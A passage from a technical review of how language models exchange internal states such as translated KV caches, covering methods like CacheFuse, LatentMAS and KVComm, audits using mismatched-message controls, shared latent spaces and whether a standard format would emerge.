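Here T is the first translated layer and L is the last layer. If δ = 0.1 and the network has 28 layers, an error at layer 4 could become 9.8 times as large by the last layer, while an error at layer 20 could only about double. Lee and colleagues call this propagation error, and it is the reason not to start translating too early.

Later layers can also cancel part of an error. Suppose the error after the last translated layer has length 10. The remaining layers might shorten it by 6 and add 3 at right angles to it, which leaves an error of √(4² + 3²) = 5. If the last translated layer is also the last layer of the network, nothing can reduce the error and it stays at 10. This correction deficit is the reason not to translate too late in the network.

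The mathematics only limits how much an error can grow or shrink, so it doesn't prove that the middle of the network is best. Lee and colleagues' evidence for the middle comes from translating GPT-2's cache for another copy of GPT-2. Using a single translator and no correction loss, they moved a block of six translated layers through the model's 12 layers and found that the loss was highest when the block was near either end. With the full method, the loss fell steadily as the block moved later, and F1 hardly depended on its position. So translating late was a problem mainly for the simpler method, at least in GPT-2.

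### Results across three model families

The main experiment used Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B. Accuracy is averaged over BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), PubMedQA (questions about medical abstracts) and MMLU-Redux. On SQuAD and NewsQA, where the answer is a short phrase from a passage, F1 measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

| Sender to receiver | Accuracy, normal reading | Accuracy, translated | F1, normal reading | F1, translated |
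|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Gemma | 43.4 | 43.3 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Qwen to Gemma | 43.4 | 41.0 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Gemma to Llama | 67.4 | 57.2 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Qwen to Llama | 67.4 | 66.2 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Llama to Qwen | 71.6 | 71.2 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Gemma to Qwen | 71.6 | 66.6 | 0.24 | 0.41 |

Average accuracy with translation was 57.6%, or 95% of the receivers' accuracy with normal reading. The best competing method, Interlat, averaged 39.1%. The worst drop was on PubMedQA, where Llama's score fell from 72% to 44% with Gemma as the sender.

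These results show that a receiver can tolerate translated keys and values from an unrelated model in about a third of its layers. They don't show how much information the receiver got from the translated cache, because it also processed the document itself. A mismatched-message control, with the translated cache of a different document in those layers, would help to measure this.

The translators' training also leaves room for this doubt. Lee and colleagues trained them on web text cut into pieces of 128 tokens, using half of each piece as the document and half as the text to predict. Training lasted 500 steps of 16 pieces each, or about a million tokens. It didn't include the test questions, which is a point in the translators' favour. But the translators in a related experiment with Llama and Qwen had 2.2 billion parameters, and a million tokens is very little to learn a full translation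 between two models from.

Lee and colleagues gave the competing methods the same short training as their own, although Fu and colleagues had trained Cache-to-Cache on 500,000 examples. Lee and colleagues also tested only the projection version of Cache-to-Cache, which had done worse than guessing in Fu and colleagues' experiments. The gap between 57.6% and 39.1% therefore probably overstates the new method's advantage over the others at their best.

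Oddly, translated caches gave higher F1 scores than normal reading in four of the six pairs. Lee and colleagues tentatively suggest an effect like regularisation, in which translation emphasises the information relevant to the task. The gains can't come only from the sender being a better reader, because Qwen had the lowest F1 of the three models, yet its cache raised Llama's score the most. Llama's score also rose, from 0.44 to 0.53, when the sender was another copy of Llama.

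Another possibility is that translation changed how the receivers phrased their answers. If the correct answer is "next spring", the response "Construction is expected to begin next spring" gets an F1 of only 0.44, even though it is also correct. Training on plain web text might have made answers shorter. This is a guess, but Qwen's score of 0.24 with normal reading is low enough to suggest a problem with answer format.

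Lee and colleagues also had ten agents, alternately Llama and Qwen, discuss questions that require several steps of reasoning. Their method answered 70% correctly and Interlat 65%, a difference of one question out of 20. It used about a third as much cache memory per generated token, partly because it deleted most agents' caches after their turns, which the runs of the rival methods did not.

### Blending caches without training

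Khare's method, CacheFuse, does without a translator. Both models read the question, and the receiver answers from a weighted average of their caches:

C = θ C_sender + (1 − θ) C_receiver

This requires the two caches to have the same number of layers and heads, and the same number of values per head. Khare also used only models with the same tokenizer, so that each token had one counterpart. The Qwen3 pairs whose caches Khare swapped meet these conditions, but most pairs of models from different companies don't.

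The best blend raised the 4B model's accuracy by up to 8.6 points and scored higher than the 8B model alone on all four tests. But these figures use whichever θ did best on the test questions themselves. Khare also reports scores for each θ on 1,000 training questions from two of the tests. The last column of the table shows the results if θ is chosen using those training scores instead.

| Sender to receiver | Test | Receiver alone | Sender alone | Best θ on the test | θ chosen in advance |
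|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B to 4B | ARC-Challenge | 87.0 | 91.2 | 91.7 | 91.2 |
| 8B to 4B | OpenBookQA | 78.0 | 85.0 | 86.6 | 84.4 |
| 1.7B to 0.6B | ARC-Challenge | 52.7 | 73.9 | 61.1 | 61.1 |
| 1.7B to 0.6B | OpenBookQA | 53.6 | 65.4 | 54.6 | 53.4 |

When θ was chosen in advance, the blend still improved the receiver's performance in three of the four cases, but the receiver never outperformed the sender. Using the blend also took about as long as using the larger model. On ARC-Challenge, the 8B model took 2.57 seconds per answer, and the 4B model with the blended cache took 2.56.

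The smaller pair could use only a little of the sender's cache. Its accuracy on ARC-Challenge peaked at θ = 0.2 and fell to 39% at θ = 0.5, well below the receiver's accuracy alone. The 4B model did best with about equal shares of the two caches, which fits its earlier success with the 8B model's unmixed cache. CacheFuse therefore seems to work better the more two models' coordinates already agree.

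### When the receiver has not read the text

A cache is most useful as a message when the receiver has no other access to the text, and this case is also the fairest test of a translator. Chen and colleagues trained a translator for it in two stages. The translator first learned to reproduce the cache the receiver would have built from the same text. It then learned to make the receiver generate good answers, sometimes with the question available and sometimes without it. The translator has separate small networks for the keys and values of each head in the receiver.

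In six pairings of Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, receivers that saw only the translated cache solved 64–82% of MATH-500 problems, which they could hardly have done without recovering the problems from the cache. Chen and colleagues had trained the translators on similar mathematics problems, but the receivers also correctly answered 82–90% of OpenBookQA questions, which weren't in the training data. When the cache was translated from Mistral 7B to Qwen3-4B, a model from a different company, it worked better than a text message on the three tests related to the training data and worse on the other three.

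Yun and colleagues worked only with models from different families. They found that an accurate copy of the cache isn't necessarily a useful one. If P holds the receiver's normal attention weights and V its normal values, and P̂ and V̂ are their translated versions, the error in what attention retrieves is

P̂V̂ − PV = (P̂ − P)V + P̂(V̂ − V)

The first term comes from errors in the keys, which can redirect attention to the wrong tokens. Suppose a query gives two tokens scores of 2 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If errors in the keys change both scores to 1, both weights become 0.5. A map fitted to minimise average error makes this more likely, because it tends to predict values closer to the average than the real ones are, which makes the keys more alike. In Yun and colleagues' tests, such a map reproduced the cache more accurately than their own method did but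 distorted the receiver's attention more.

Their method, HeteroFold, instead gives the translated keys and values the same mean and covariance as the receiver's own. It then adjusts them until the receiver's attention weights and outputs are close to those its own cache would produce. The translation is still one affine map for the keys and one for the values at each layer. Translating a 32,000-token cache from Llama 3.1 8B to Ministral 3 14B was 10.7 times faster than having the receiver read the tokens itself.

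On HotpotQA, the receivers' F1 scores were 3 to 26 points out of 100 lower with HeteroFold than when they processed the documents themselves. But on ARC-Challenge, Llama 3.1 8B scored 90% from the larger Ministral model's cache and 83% from the original text. The questions were the same in both cases, so the extra accuracy probably came from Ministral's earlier processing of them.

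## Checking that the receiver uses what was sent

A receiver can score higher with another model's cache without using its contents. As with hidden states, any message may change the length or format of the receiver's answers, and training the interface may be enough to improve the receiver. If a cache from a different question raises the score just as much, the gain can't be due to the content of the correct cache.

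Two audits from the summer of 2026 applied this mismatched-message control to systems that other researchers had released. Both examined LatentMAS, and one also examined KVComm and Cache-to-Cache.

### LatentMAS and KVComm

Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, designed LatentMAS for groups of agents that are all copies of one checkpoint with different instructions. In the simplest arrangement, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work on a question in turn:

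1. The planner reads the question and its instructions, which builds its cache.
2. Instead of writing text, it feeds its last hidden state back in as its next input, for up to 80 steps. Zou and colleagues call these states latent thoughts. A fixed matrix first makes each state h resemble a token embedding: e = hW, with W ≈ W_out⁺W_in. Here W_in and W_out are the model's input and output embedding tables, and ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse. This requires no training.
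3. The system places the planner's whole cache in front of the critic's own, layer by layer. It covers the instructions, the question and the latent thoughts.
4. The critic and the refiner do the same, and only the solver writes an answer.

Zou and colleagues report that accuracy was 2.8% higher on average than when the same agents exchanged text, and that the system was about four times as fast. They also prove that the transfer is lossless, meaning that the next agent responds as if it had taken in the previous agent's outputs directly. This is possible because the agents are copies of each other. But the theorem concerns only what reaches the receiver, so it doesn't show that the message is useful.

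KVComm also works between copies of one model, or between models fine-tuned from the same base, but it sends only some of the layers. The sender reads a document and the receiver gets only the question. To choose the layers, Shi and colleagues give each layer l the score

S(l) = αA(l) + (1 − α) exp( −(l − μ)² / 2σ² )

A(l) measures how much the question's tokens attend to the document at that layer, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The other term gives more weight to layers near a chosen depth μ, because Shi and colleagues expect the middle layers to hold the most transferable content. They found that a single example was enough to choose the layers for a whole test set.

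With two relatives of Llama 3.2 3B, the F1 score on HotpotQA was 0.23 without a message, 0.46 with 30% of the layers and 0.65 with 70%. It was 0.73 when the receiver read the document directly. These gains are good evidence of communication, since the receiver had no other access to the document. Gains in LatentMAS are harder to interpret because every agent gets the question.

### The audit, step by step

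Cheng, Das and Ramnath, who wrote *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, kept the receiver and its instructions the same and changed only the cache:

1. **True message.** The receiver gets the cache that the sender built for the current example.
2. **Mismatched message.** It gets the cache of another example from the same batch. Across the batch, the receiver sees exactly the same caches as before, but with the wrong questions, so any difference in accuracy must come from the pairing.
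3. **Zeroed message.** Every number in the cache becomes zero, while its shape stays the same.
4. **Random message.** The cache contains random numbers with the same mean and variance as the true one in each layer.

Two more conditions are possible when the sender has private facts. In one, the sender reads facts of the same form that don't answer the question. In the other, the receiver gets the true facts as text in its prompt, which checks that the receiver can do the task at all.

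The difference between the true and the zeroed message then splits into two parts:

true − zeroed = (true − mismatched) + (mismatched − zeroed)

The first part is the value of having the right content, and the second is the value of having any working cache instead of zeros.

Cheng and colleagues used two kinds of task. In one, only the sender is given the information needed to answer. The sender reads four lines such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel", in which the names and signal words are random strings, and the receiver has to say which of four names, labelled A to D, goes with a given signal word. The other kind is ordinary benchmarks, which the receiver can attempt alone. If they had run only the benchmarks, finding that a mismatched cache did no harm could have meant either that the receiver didn't need the content or that the channel couldn't carry it.

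### When only the sender knows the answer

The table shows how many of 500 questions the receiver answered correctly, averaged over three runs. The receiver was always Qwen3-8B. Guessing would give 125 correct answers on average.

| What the receiver got | LatentMAS | KVComm | Cache-to-Cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cache | 500 | 158 | 115 |
| Cache from another example | 55 | 113 | 114 |
| Cache built from irrelevant facts | 122 | 119 | 107 |
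| Zeroed cache | 9 | 121 | 30 |
| The facts as text | 500 | 499 | 499 |

LatentMAS scored 500 out of 500 in all three runs. When the receiver was given another example's cache, it scored below chance because it answered from the wrong list. About 64% of its answers would have been correct for the other example, compared with 21–23% when the sender had read irrelevant facts. Results were almost as high with Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B and Microsoft's phi-4, and Mistral-Nemo-12B answered 84–86% correctly. Qwen3-8B still got a perfect score when the facts were in short paragraphs instead of a list.

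A perfect score between copies is less remarkable than it looks, because copies can use each other's caches without translation. The latent thoughts may also have contributed little. In another LatentMAS mode, which discards the cached text and keeps only the newest latent thoughts, accuracy fell to about 3.5% with both the true and the mismatched cache. The private facts therefore seem to have been in the cached text. The test doesn't prove that the latent thoughts held no information, because most answers also became unreadable in this mode.

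KVComm transferred some content, since the true cache beat the mismatched one in every run. The margin was 7 to 11 percentage points, about a tenth of the effect in LatentMAS. It may have been small partly because Cheng and colleagues sent only 11 of 36 layers, close to the 30% option that sometimes did not help in Shi and colleagues' own experiments. For one pair of Qwen2.5 models, F1 on HotpotQA was 0.13 without a message, 0.02 with 30% of the layers and 0.41 with 70%, so sending more layers might have given a much better result in the audit too.

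Cheng and colleagues detected no transfer of the private facts with Cache-to-Cache. The difference in score between the true and the mismatched cache was +2.0, +0.6 and −1.8 points in the three runs. Zeroing the released projector's output lowered the score to 30, so the projector did affect the receiver. Random strings are unlike the text Fu and colleagues used to train the projector, so Cheng and colleagues repeated the test with the facts in sentences. They again detected no transfer, although the receiver often failed to give a readable answer.

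This is a harder task than the one Cache-to-Cache was built for. Its fusers correct a cache that the receiver has already built from the same question, so those corrections would probably have to carry any facts that only the sender had read. The audited pair, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, is also not in Fu and colleagues' main results. It appears once, in a comparison of model sizes, with a small gain. Cheng and colleagues therefore don't claim that the published gains are spurious.

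*Close Enough is Nowhere Near* (2026) reports that no cache constructed from another model's worked as a replacement for a frozen model's own, which is a more general reason to expect problems when different models exchange caches. It proposes keeping the receiver's cache intact, adding the sender's as extra context, and training only how the receiver queries that context.

### When the receiver can solve the task alone

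On ordinary benchmarks, replacing LatentMAS's cache with one from another example made almost no difference. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five runs of 500 questions. MedQA is a set of medical exam questions.

| Model and test | No cache | True cache | Another example's cache | Zeroed cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 92.4 | 90.8 | 89.2 | 92.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 95.6 | 88.3 | 88.1 | 95.8 |
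| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 93.0 | 93.7 | 93.7 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 96.6 | 96.6 | 97.0 | 96.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, MedQA | 64.2 | 75.2 | 74.8 | 60.5 |

Cheng and colleagues used an equivalence test, because failing to detect a difference doesn't establish that there is none. Before looking at the results, they chose a margin of 2.8 points, taken from the average gain that Zou and colleagues report. Roughly, a comparison passes if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin. All seven comparisons with Qwen3 models passed, including two with the 14-billion-parameter version, and no interval reached beyond 2.14 points. Only Qwen3-4B on GSM8K showed a detectable benefit from the right cache, of 1.5 points. Mistral-Nemo showed no detectable benefit, but its results varied too much to pass the test.

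The cache affected the receivers' answers, since replacing it with random numbers lowered accuracy to below 2% in every Qwen3 comparison. On ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-4B scored about seven points lower with either cache than without a message.

On MedQA, either cache raised the score by about 11 points, perhaps largely because it changed the format of the answers. When the receiver worked alone, the scoring program could not read 554 of its 2,500 answers and counted them as wrong. With the true cache, only 34 were unreadable. Among the readable answers, 82% were correct when the receiver worked alone and 76% when it had the true cache, though the questions that led to unreadable answers may have been harder.

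In another test with the private facts, Cheng and colleagues gave the receiver the text as well as a cache. It scored 500 out of 500 whether the cache was the true one, contained irrelevant facts or came from another example. This fits the view that the message matters only when the receiver lacks the content, although the right cache could not have improved on a score that was already perfect with the wrong ones.

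The 2.8-point margin is an imperfect standard because Zou and colleagues measured an average gain over agents that exchange text, across nine benchmarks, while the audit compares one cache with another. On the audit's three benchmarks, the gains they reported for the models concerned were small, ranging from −1.6 to +2.3 points. Their larger gains, of up to 5.4 points, came partly from programming tests. The right content might matter more on those tests, but they had too few problems for Cheng and colleagues' design.

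The whole audit is also limited to one released configuration of each system. The private facts were artificial, even in the version with sentences, and no model had more than 14 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems. Cheng and colleagues also couldn't get LatentMAS to produce readable answers with Llama 3.2 3B, although Zou and colleagues report results for Llama models of that size.

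The developers of the three systems don't seem to have published a reply. The closest thing to a defence of LatentMAS is an experiment by Zou and colleagues, in which replacing the cache with text lowered accuracy. But they cut that text to its last 128 tokens. Cheng and colleagues report that agents scored 92.3% on GSM8K when they exchanged full text and 85.5% when they exchanged the shortened text, so the drop in accuracy may come from shortening the text rather than from replacing the cache.

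### Effects that cancel out

Zhang and Emu independently audited LatentMAS and found that an overall effect near zero can hide two larger effects that nearly cancel. The first is the change in accuracy when the receiver gets a message from another example instead of no message. The second is the further change when it gets the right message instead. The table gives both effects in percentage points.

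| Model and test | Effect of another example's message | Added by the right content | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | −6.17 | +5.17 | −1.00 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | +3.96 | −2.29 | +1.67 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | +8.33 | +6.67 | +15.00 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | +8.13 | +1.88 | +10.00 |

The message barely changed Qwen3-4B's overall accuracy on GSM8K, because receiving any message lowered accuracy by about six points and the right content raised it by about five. On MATH-500 the overall gains were large, but a message about a different problem produced more than half of each gain. Zhang and Emu limited answers to 2,048 tokens while letting the models reason at length, so a message may have helped the receiver finish within the limit, but this is a guess.

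Both audits found that on GSM8K the right content helped the 4B model but not the 8B one. They differ on the size of the benefit, which Cheng and colleagues put at 1.5 points. Their estimate is probably better because they ran 500 questions five times, while Zhang and Emu used 100 questions for the 4B model and 60 for the 8B, and only 40 to 60 on MATH-500. Zhang and Emu's confidence intervals exclude zero for both parts of the −1.00 but are too wide to show that any effect is negligible.

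Zhang and Emu also tested whether the benefit required a second agent, by having the receiver produce its own message about the same question with the same amount of computation. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B did two points worse with the sender's message than with its own, a difference that could be due to chance. The right content helped it, but it might have benefited as much from doing more computation itself. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B did 10 points better with the sender's message than with its own (four questions out of 40, with a confidence interval of 2.5 to 20 points).

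A mismatched message can also do harm, and comparing the right message with a harmful one exaggerates the benefit of communication. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* tested two diffusion language models, which write by repeatedly revising a partly blank answer instead of adding one word after another. Each model was given one of the two facts needed to answer a science question. Accuracy was 72.6% without a message, 80.8% with the right one and 46.8% with one from another question. The right message therefore improved accuracy by 8 points over no message, compared with 34 points over the wrong message.

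Changing a single fact in the sender's input avoids this problem. In another task from the same paper, one model was told which of ten slots to look up and the other had a table of codes. When the researchers replaced an entry in the table, the final answer changed to the new code every time. A badly matched message could cause wrong answers, but it couldn't make the receiver give the new code each time.

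### Audits of newer translators

*Draft-KV* (Wu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested Cache-to-Cache on the kind of task it was designed for. It gave both models the same question and used the released fuser from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B, one of the pairs in Fu and colleagues' main results.

| Test | Gain over the receiver alone | Part that depended on the right message |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 12.29 | −0.47 |
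| OpenBookQA | 13.40 | 0.00 |
| ARC-Challenge | 15.44 | 0.42 |

This result is more damaging than Cheng and colleagues' because it reproduces large gains and shows that they hardly depended on what the sender had read. It also fits Fu and colleagues' own finding that a second copy of the receiver was nearly as good a sender as a different model. The fuser seems to work mainly as an add-on that improves the receiver.

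Wu and colleagues, who developed a competing system, trained several Cache-to-Cache fusers themselves. In 20 comparisons using four of these fusers, the effect of the right message was statistically indistinguishable from zero in 13 and within a few points of zero in the other seven. Their wider set of fusers is weaker evidence about Cache-to-Cache, because most of them made the receiver perform worse than it did alone, and Fu and colleagues might have trained them more successfully.

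In Wu and colleagues' own system, the sender drafts an answer and then transmits the keys and values of the draft, but not those of the question. The receiver reads them through a separate attention branch, so its own cache stays intact. With Qwen3-8B as the sender and Qwen2.5-0.5B as the receiver, accuracy on MMLU-Redux was 78.0% with the right message, 36.4% with a mismatched one and 37.5% with none. When a smaller sender transmitted the cache of the question through the same kind of interface, the right message added only 0.1 points, compared with 28.2 for the draft. Earlier translators may therefore be weak partly because of what they send. A receiver that has already read the question may not gain much from a second model's reading of it.

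The draft ends with the sender's answer, and the receiver may be using little more than that. In all three mismatched examples that Wu and colleagues discuss in detail, the receiver chose the letter that was correct for the other question. On ARC-Challenge, however, the receiver correctly answered 24% of the questions that the sender got wrong, so it wasn't only copying the sender's answer.

Wu and colleagues also ran a harder test that split the evidence for each HotpotQA question between the two models. With Qwen3-8B as the sender, 42.5% of the answers matched the reference exactly, compared with 35.2% for the sender alone and 32.3% for the receiver alone. A mismatched message lowered the result to 15.1%. The result also depended heavily on the sender's quality. With Qwen3-0.6B as the sender, even the matching message reduced the receiver's score from 32.3% to 21.9%.

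Some newer translators avoid part of the ambiguity because the receiver never reads the original text. *CacheLink* (2026) starts with a linear map between two models' caches, then trains it through the frozen receiver. The training changed the squared error of the translated cache by less than 0.4%, but it substantially changed the receiver's attention and next-token predictions and improved 26 of 28 results. As in Yun and colleagues' tests, the accuracy of the copy did not reliably predict its usefulness. *LatentPort* translates a recurrent state as well as the KV cache from a 4-billion-parameter model to a 9-billion-parameter one. It includes a control for whether the state comes from the correct source text, and reports that the control supports useful transfer.

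## Connecting many different models

Almost every translator described so far connects one particular sender to one particular receiver. If any of N models may send to any other, the group needs N(N − 1) translators, because a translator from A to B doesn't also translate from B to A. Khare objects that relying on pairs makes these systems hard to deploy. In the main alternative, every model writes to and reads from a common space, which takes two adapters per model.

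| Distinct models | Translators between pairs | Adapters for a common space |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 90 | 20 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 200 |

A common space needs fewer parts than pairwise translation only when there are more than three models. Replacing one model out of ten means fitting 18 new translators in the pairwise design, but only two new adapters with a common space. The number of parts depends on the number of distinct models, not the number of running agents, so a thousand copies of one checkpoint need no translators. However, a common space requires two conversions per message instead of one, and it has to suit all the models at once.

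### A shared space for caches

*Latent Space Communication via K-V Cache Alignment*, by Dery, Yahav and colleagues, compares its design to an interlingua, an intermediate language used in machine translation. One adapter turns a model's cache into a single long vector per token, with no division into layers, and the other rebuilds a cache from such vectors. The models can therefore have different numbers of layers, and no one has to decide which layers correspond.

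To train the adapters, a sender reads the start of a text, usually 128 tokens. Its cache passes through the common space to a receiver, which has to predict the rest of the text. If In and Out are the two kinds of adapter, the loss is

L = Σ −log pⱼ( rest of text | Outⱼ(Inᵢ(cacheᵢ)) ), over senders i and receivers j

Only the adapters change during training. Dery and colleagues also tried penalising differences between the translated cache and the receiver's own, but this raised the prediction loss from about 3.41 to between 3.50 and 3.63. Three models have nine routes, including those from each model back to itself. Training on just one route per step still gave an average loss of 3.53, compared with 3.46 when the models used their own caches.

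The table shows the loss for two models with 200 million parameters that differed only in their random seeds.

| Cache of the earlier text | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 3.09 | 3.12 |
| The other model's, unchanged | 4.94 | 3.97 |
| The other model's, through linear maps | 3.09 | 3.11 |
| The other model's, through the largest adapters | 3.06 | 3.08 |

Linear maps were enough to match the receiver's own cache, though the common space had to be eight times as wide as the caches. A model's own cache also became more useful after being mapped into the common space and back, so the slightly better scores in the last row don't show that the other model contributed anything. Prediction loss can also understate flaws in the message, because the receiver reads the later text itself and depends less on the message as it goes on.

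Dery and colleagues then added a fourth model to a pool of three. They trained its adapters with only two of the existing models and left all the old adapters frozen. The new model could still exchange caches with the third, with only a mild loss compared with the trained routes. This is good evidence that the pool shared a common space rather than relying on separate links between pairs of models. But all four models had the same architecture, vocabulary and training data. The wider experiments covered different sizes and languages, though never models from different developers.

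Each adapter is about a quarter of the size of its model, so joining the pool adds roughly half the model's size. Training took 50,000 steps of at least 256 texts each, or at least 12.8 million texts in total.

### A failed retest

When Lee and colleagues compared the same design with their own translators, it performed very poorly. Its average accuracy on three question-answering tests ranged from 0% to 36% across nine combinations of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, and was 0% for five of them.

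Two of the zeros came from sending a model's cache through the space and back to the same model, so differences between models can't explain them. The most likely cause is too little training. Lee and colleagues trained the adapters as briefly as their own translators, on at most 1/1,600 as many texts as the original experiments used, even though the adapters for one Llama and Qwen pair had 3.5 billion parameters. They may also have got some details of the method wrong, since there was no official code and they had to rebuild it from the paper. Their own method's task was easier because the receiving model also gets the text.

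The retest is therefore weak evidence against common spaces in general. It does suggest that this one takes a lot of training to set up, and Dery and colleagues' experiments don't show that it would work between unrelated commercial models, even with enough training.

### Messages in place of pictures

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Wormhole*, put messages where the vectors of a picture would normally enter a model that accepts images:

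1. The sender feeds its hidden states back as input instead of writing text, for 1,024 steps in training.
2. An encoder compresses these states into 1,026 vectors of 512 numbers each.
3. One affine map converts the vectors to the coordinates of a chosen reference model, and another converts them to the receiver's.
4. The receiver's decoder uses them to alter the embeddings of a dummy image, which the receiver then reads along with its instructions.

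The message always has about 525,000 numbers, however long the text was, and the models' tokenizers don't need to match.

Each encoder–decoder pair trains with only its own model. The model first reads a text normally, and the pair then learns to produce image vectors that lead the model to nearly the same hidden state and next-token probabilities. Training takes 400 steps of two texts each. The affine maps come from a least-squares fit to 300 anchor texts that all the models process. Ten models would need ten encoder–decoder pairs and 18 affine maps, two for each model except the reference.

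The pool had four models from different developers, with 1.6 to 4 billion parameters each. Across six teams and nine benchmarks, accuracy was 6.0 points higher on average with the new channel than when the same models exchanged text, and the teams were 1.69 times as fast. The accuracy gain varied a lot. A team of SmolVLM2 and Qwen averaged 52.1% with the new channel and 45.2% with text. A team of Gemma and Qwen averaged 54.5% with the new channel and 52.7% with text, but the new channel did worse than text on school mathematics and medical questions.

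The teams use the roles and prompts from LatentMAS, and as in LatentMAS, the receiver can attempt these benchmarks without a message. The SmolVLM2 and Qwen team scored 53.8% with adapters trained on 90 texts, no worse than with adapters trained on 3,000. A model can therefore join the pool with very little training data, but the result also casts doubt on the role of the messages' content, since it would be surprising if the team depended on precise messages.

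A retrieval test is more informative because only the sender had the material. Qwen was given 17 questions with their answers, and Gemma had to pick the answer to one of them. Gemma was right 36% of the time with the latent message and 34% with a written note, compared with 6% for guessing. Between two copies of Gemma, the latent message did worse than text when there were two entries (64% against 91%) and better when there were 65 (27% against 3%), with the sender's note limited to 256 tokens. So the channel carries facts from one model family to another, but not reliably.

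### How far a common origin helps

Models fine-tuned from the same base can share a cache without a trained translator if the receiver recomputes the layers that are sensitive to the swap, as in DroidSpeak. Liu, Huang and colleagues found that recomputing only those layers works badly when they are scattered through the network. The receiver needs the sender's hidden states at each layer where it restarts computation, and in the models they examined, these states are two to four times as large as the cache. They also differ slightly from the receiver's own, so each restart adds error. In one pair of models, the sensitive layers were 16–18, 20 and 25–27, and recomputing all the layers from 16 to 27 gave much more accurate outputs than three separate restarts.

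With this method, receivers processed a shared text 1.7 to 3.1 times as fast as when they read it themselves, with almost no loss of quality. Layers chosen on one dataset also worked well on new data, scoring within four points of layers chosen on the test data itself.

Even closely related models need a separate search for each pair, however, because the sensitive layers differ between pairs. The search took three hours on one graphics card for an eight-billion-parameter model, or about one hour when it treated layers two at a time. At the faster rate, ten related models that all exchange caches would need about 90 hours, which is small compared with training even one of them. The method also requires identical architectures.

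### When one of the models changes

A translator fits the weights that a model had when the translator was trained, and some updates change only those weights. *Heirloom* (2026) studies the small add-ons that adapt a phone's language model to its owner, which face much the same problem. It notes that an add-on for Qwen3-4B still loads in that model's 2507 refresh, because the refresh changed only the weights. The add-on may not work as well as before, though. Similarly, some of the updated models that Tao and colleagues tested could use their predecessors' caches, but others could not.

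A new generation usually changes more. From Qwen3 to Qwen3.5, the number of layers fell, and three of every four attention layers became linear-attention layers, which lack matching query, key and value projections. Qwen3.5 would therefore have no place for much of the output of a cache translator built for Qwen3. The vocabulary also grew by 63%, and the token IDs changed. From Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini, the number of layers and the width stayed the same, but the vocabulary became six times as large and the arrangement of attention heads changed.

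When a model's tokenizer changes, methods that match tokens one by one, including CIPHER and most cache translators, need a new alignment between the two vocabularies before anyone can refit the map. The Vision Wormhole avoids this step, though the changed model would still need a new encoder and decoder.

*LatBridge* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of replacing the sender while keeping the old connection. The tests used Interlat with two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

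| Task and receiver | Original sender | New sender, old connection | No message |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Qwen | 12.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| MATH, Llama | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 23.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| ALFWorld, Llama | 19.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

LatBridge connects the sender and receiver through a third language model that never changes. When the sender or receiver changes, only its connection to the middle model needs training. Across eight combinations of small models, accuracy averaged 14.8% on MATH and 27.3% on choosing the next action in ALFWorld. These scores are low, and the middle model also gets a prompt about the task, so it may have produced some of the correct answers itself.

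All these measurements compare a model before and after a single change. They don't show how errors build up over a series of small updates, which an operator would need to know to decide how often to refit a translator.

### Would a standard emerge?

In a population of AI systems, copies of the same model could exchange internal states without translation, and closely related models could do so with little extra work. Unrelated models would need either a translator for every pair or a common format that somebody maintains.

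The best argument for expecting such a format is that new models can apparently be adapted to an existing one. Dery and colleagues' fourth model is evidence of this, as are two results from 2026. *SharedSAE* builds one dictionary of interpretable features for several language models, freezes it, and trains only an encoder and decoder for each new model. It reports that models left out of the original group came within a few percent of the result they would have had if included. Qwen3.5-2B could also be added, although the dictionary had never been fitted to a model with linear attention. However, describing a model's states is easier than getting another model to use them.

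*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) comes closer to communication. It fits a common interface to four models, then freezes it and attaches other models. In its main test, both models read the same text, and a translation of the sender's state replaced the receiver's state for the last token. The receiver still predicted its usual next token 72–88% of the time, more often than the two models agreed on their own. The translated states were clearly usable, but when the models disagreed about a fact, the answer often matched the receiver's own. The interface may therefore be better at keeping the receiver working than at changing its answers.

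A standard would also divide the work among developers. Each would fit adapters for its own model and gain access to all the others, so joining would become more useful as more models joined. For models with public weights, outsiders could fit the adapters without the developer's help.

The objections to connecting models through their internal states are mostly about incentives and upkeep. Exchanging these states requires access to both models' internals, and companies that sell closed models have commercial reasons to refuse it. Liu's survey describes latent messages as harder than text to inspect, secure and keep compatible across versions, and recommends text for exchange between organisations. Text already works as a standard, and a new model needs no adapter to use it.

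A frozen format could also become outdated. The models it was built from determine what it can express, and later models may represent things it can't express. Its maintainers could retrain it, but then every member would need new adapters, which is the work the standard was supposed to avoid. Architectures are still changing quickly enough for this to matter, as the move from Qwen3 to Qwen3.5 shows.

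These obstacles are much smaller inside one company, which controls the weights, knows when each model will change and can fit new adapters before release. A private format for each developer's models therefore seems more likely than a universal one, at least while architectures keep changing. Systems from different developers would then still exchange text, even if systems from the same developer had switched to exchanging internal states.

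## Choosing between internal states and text

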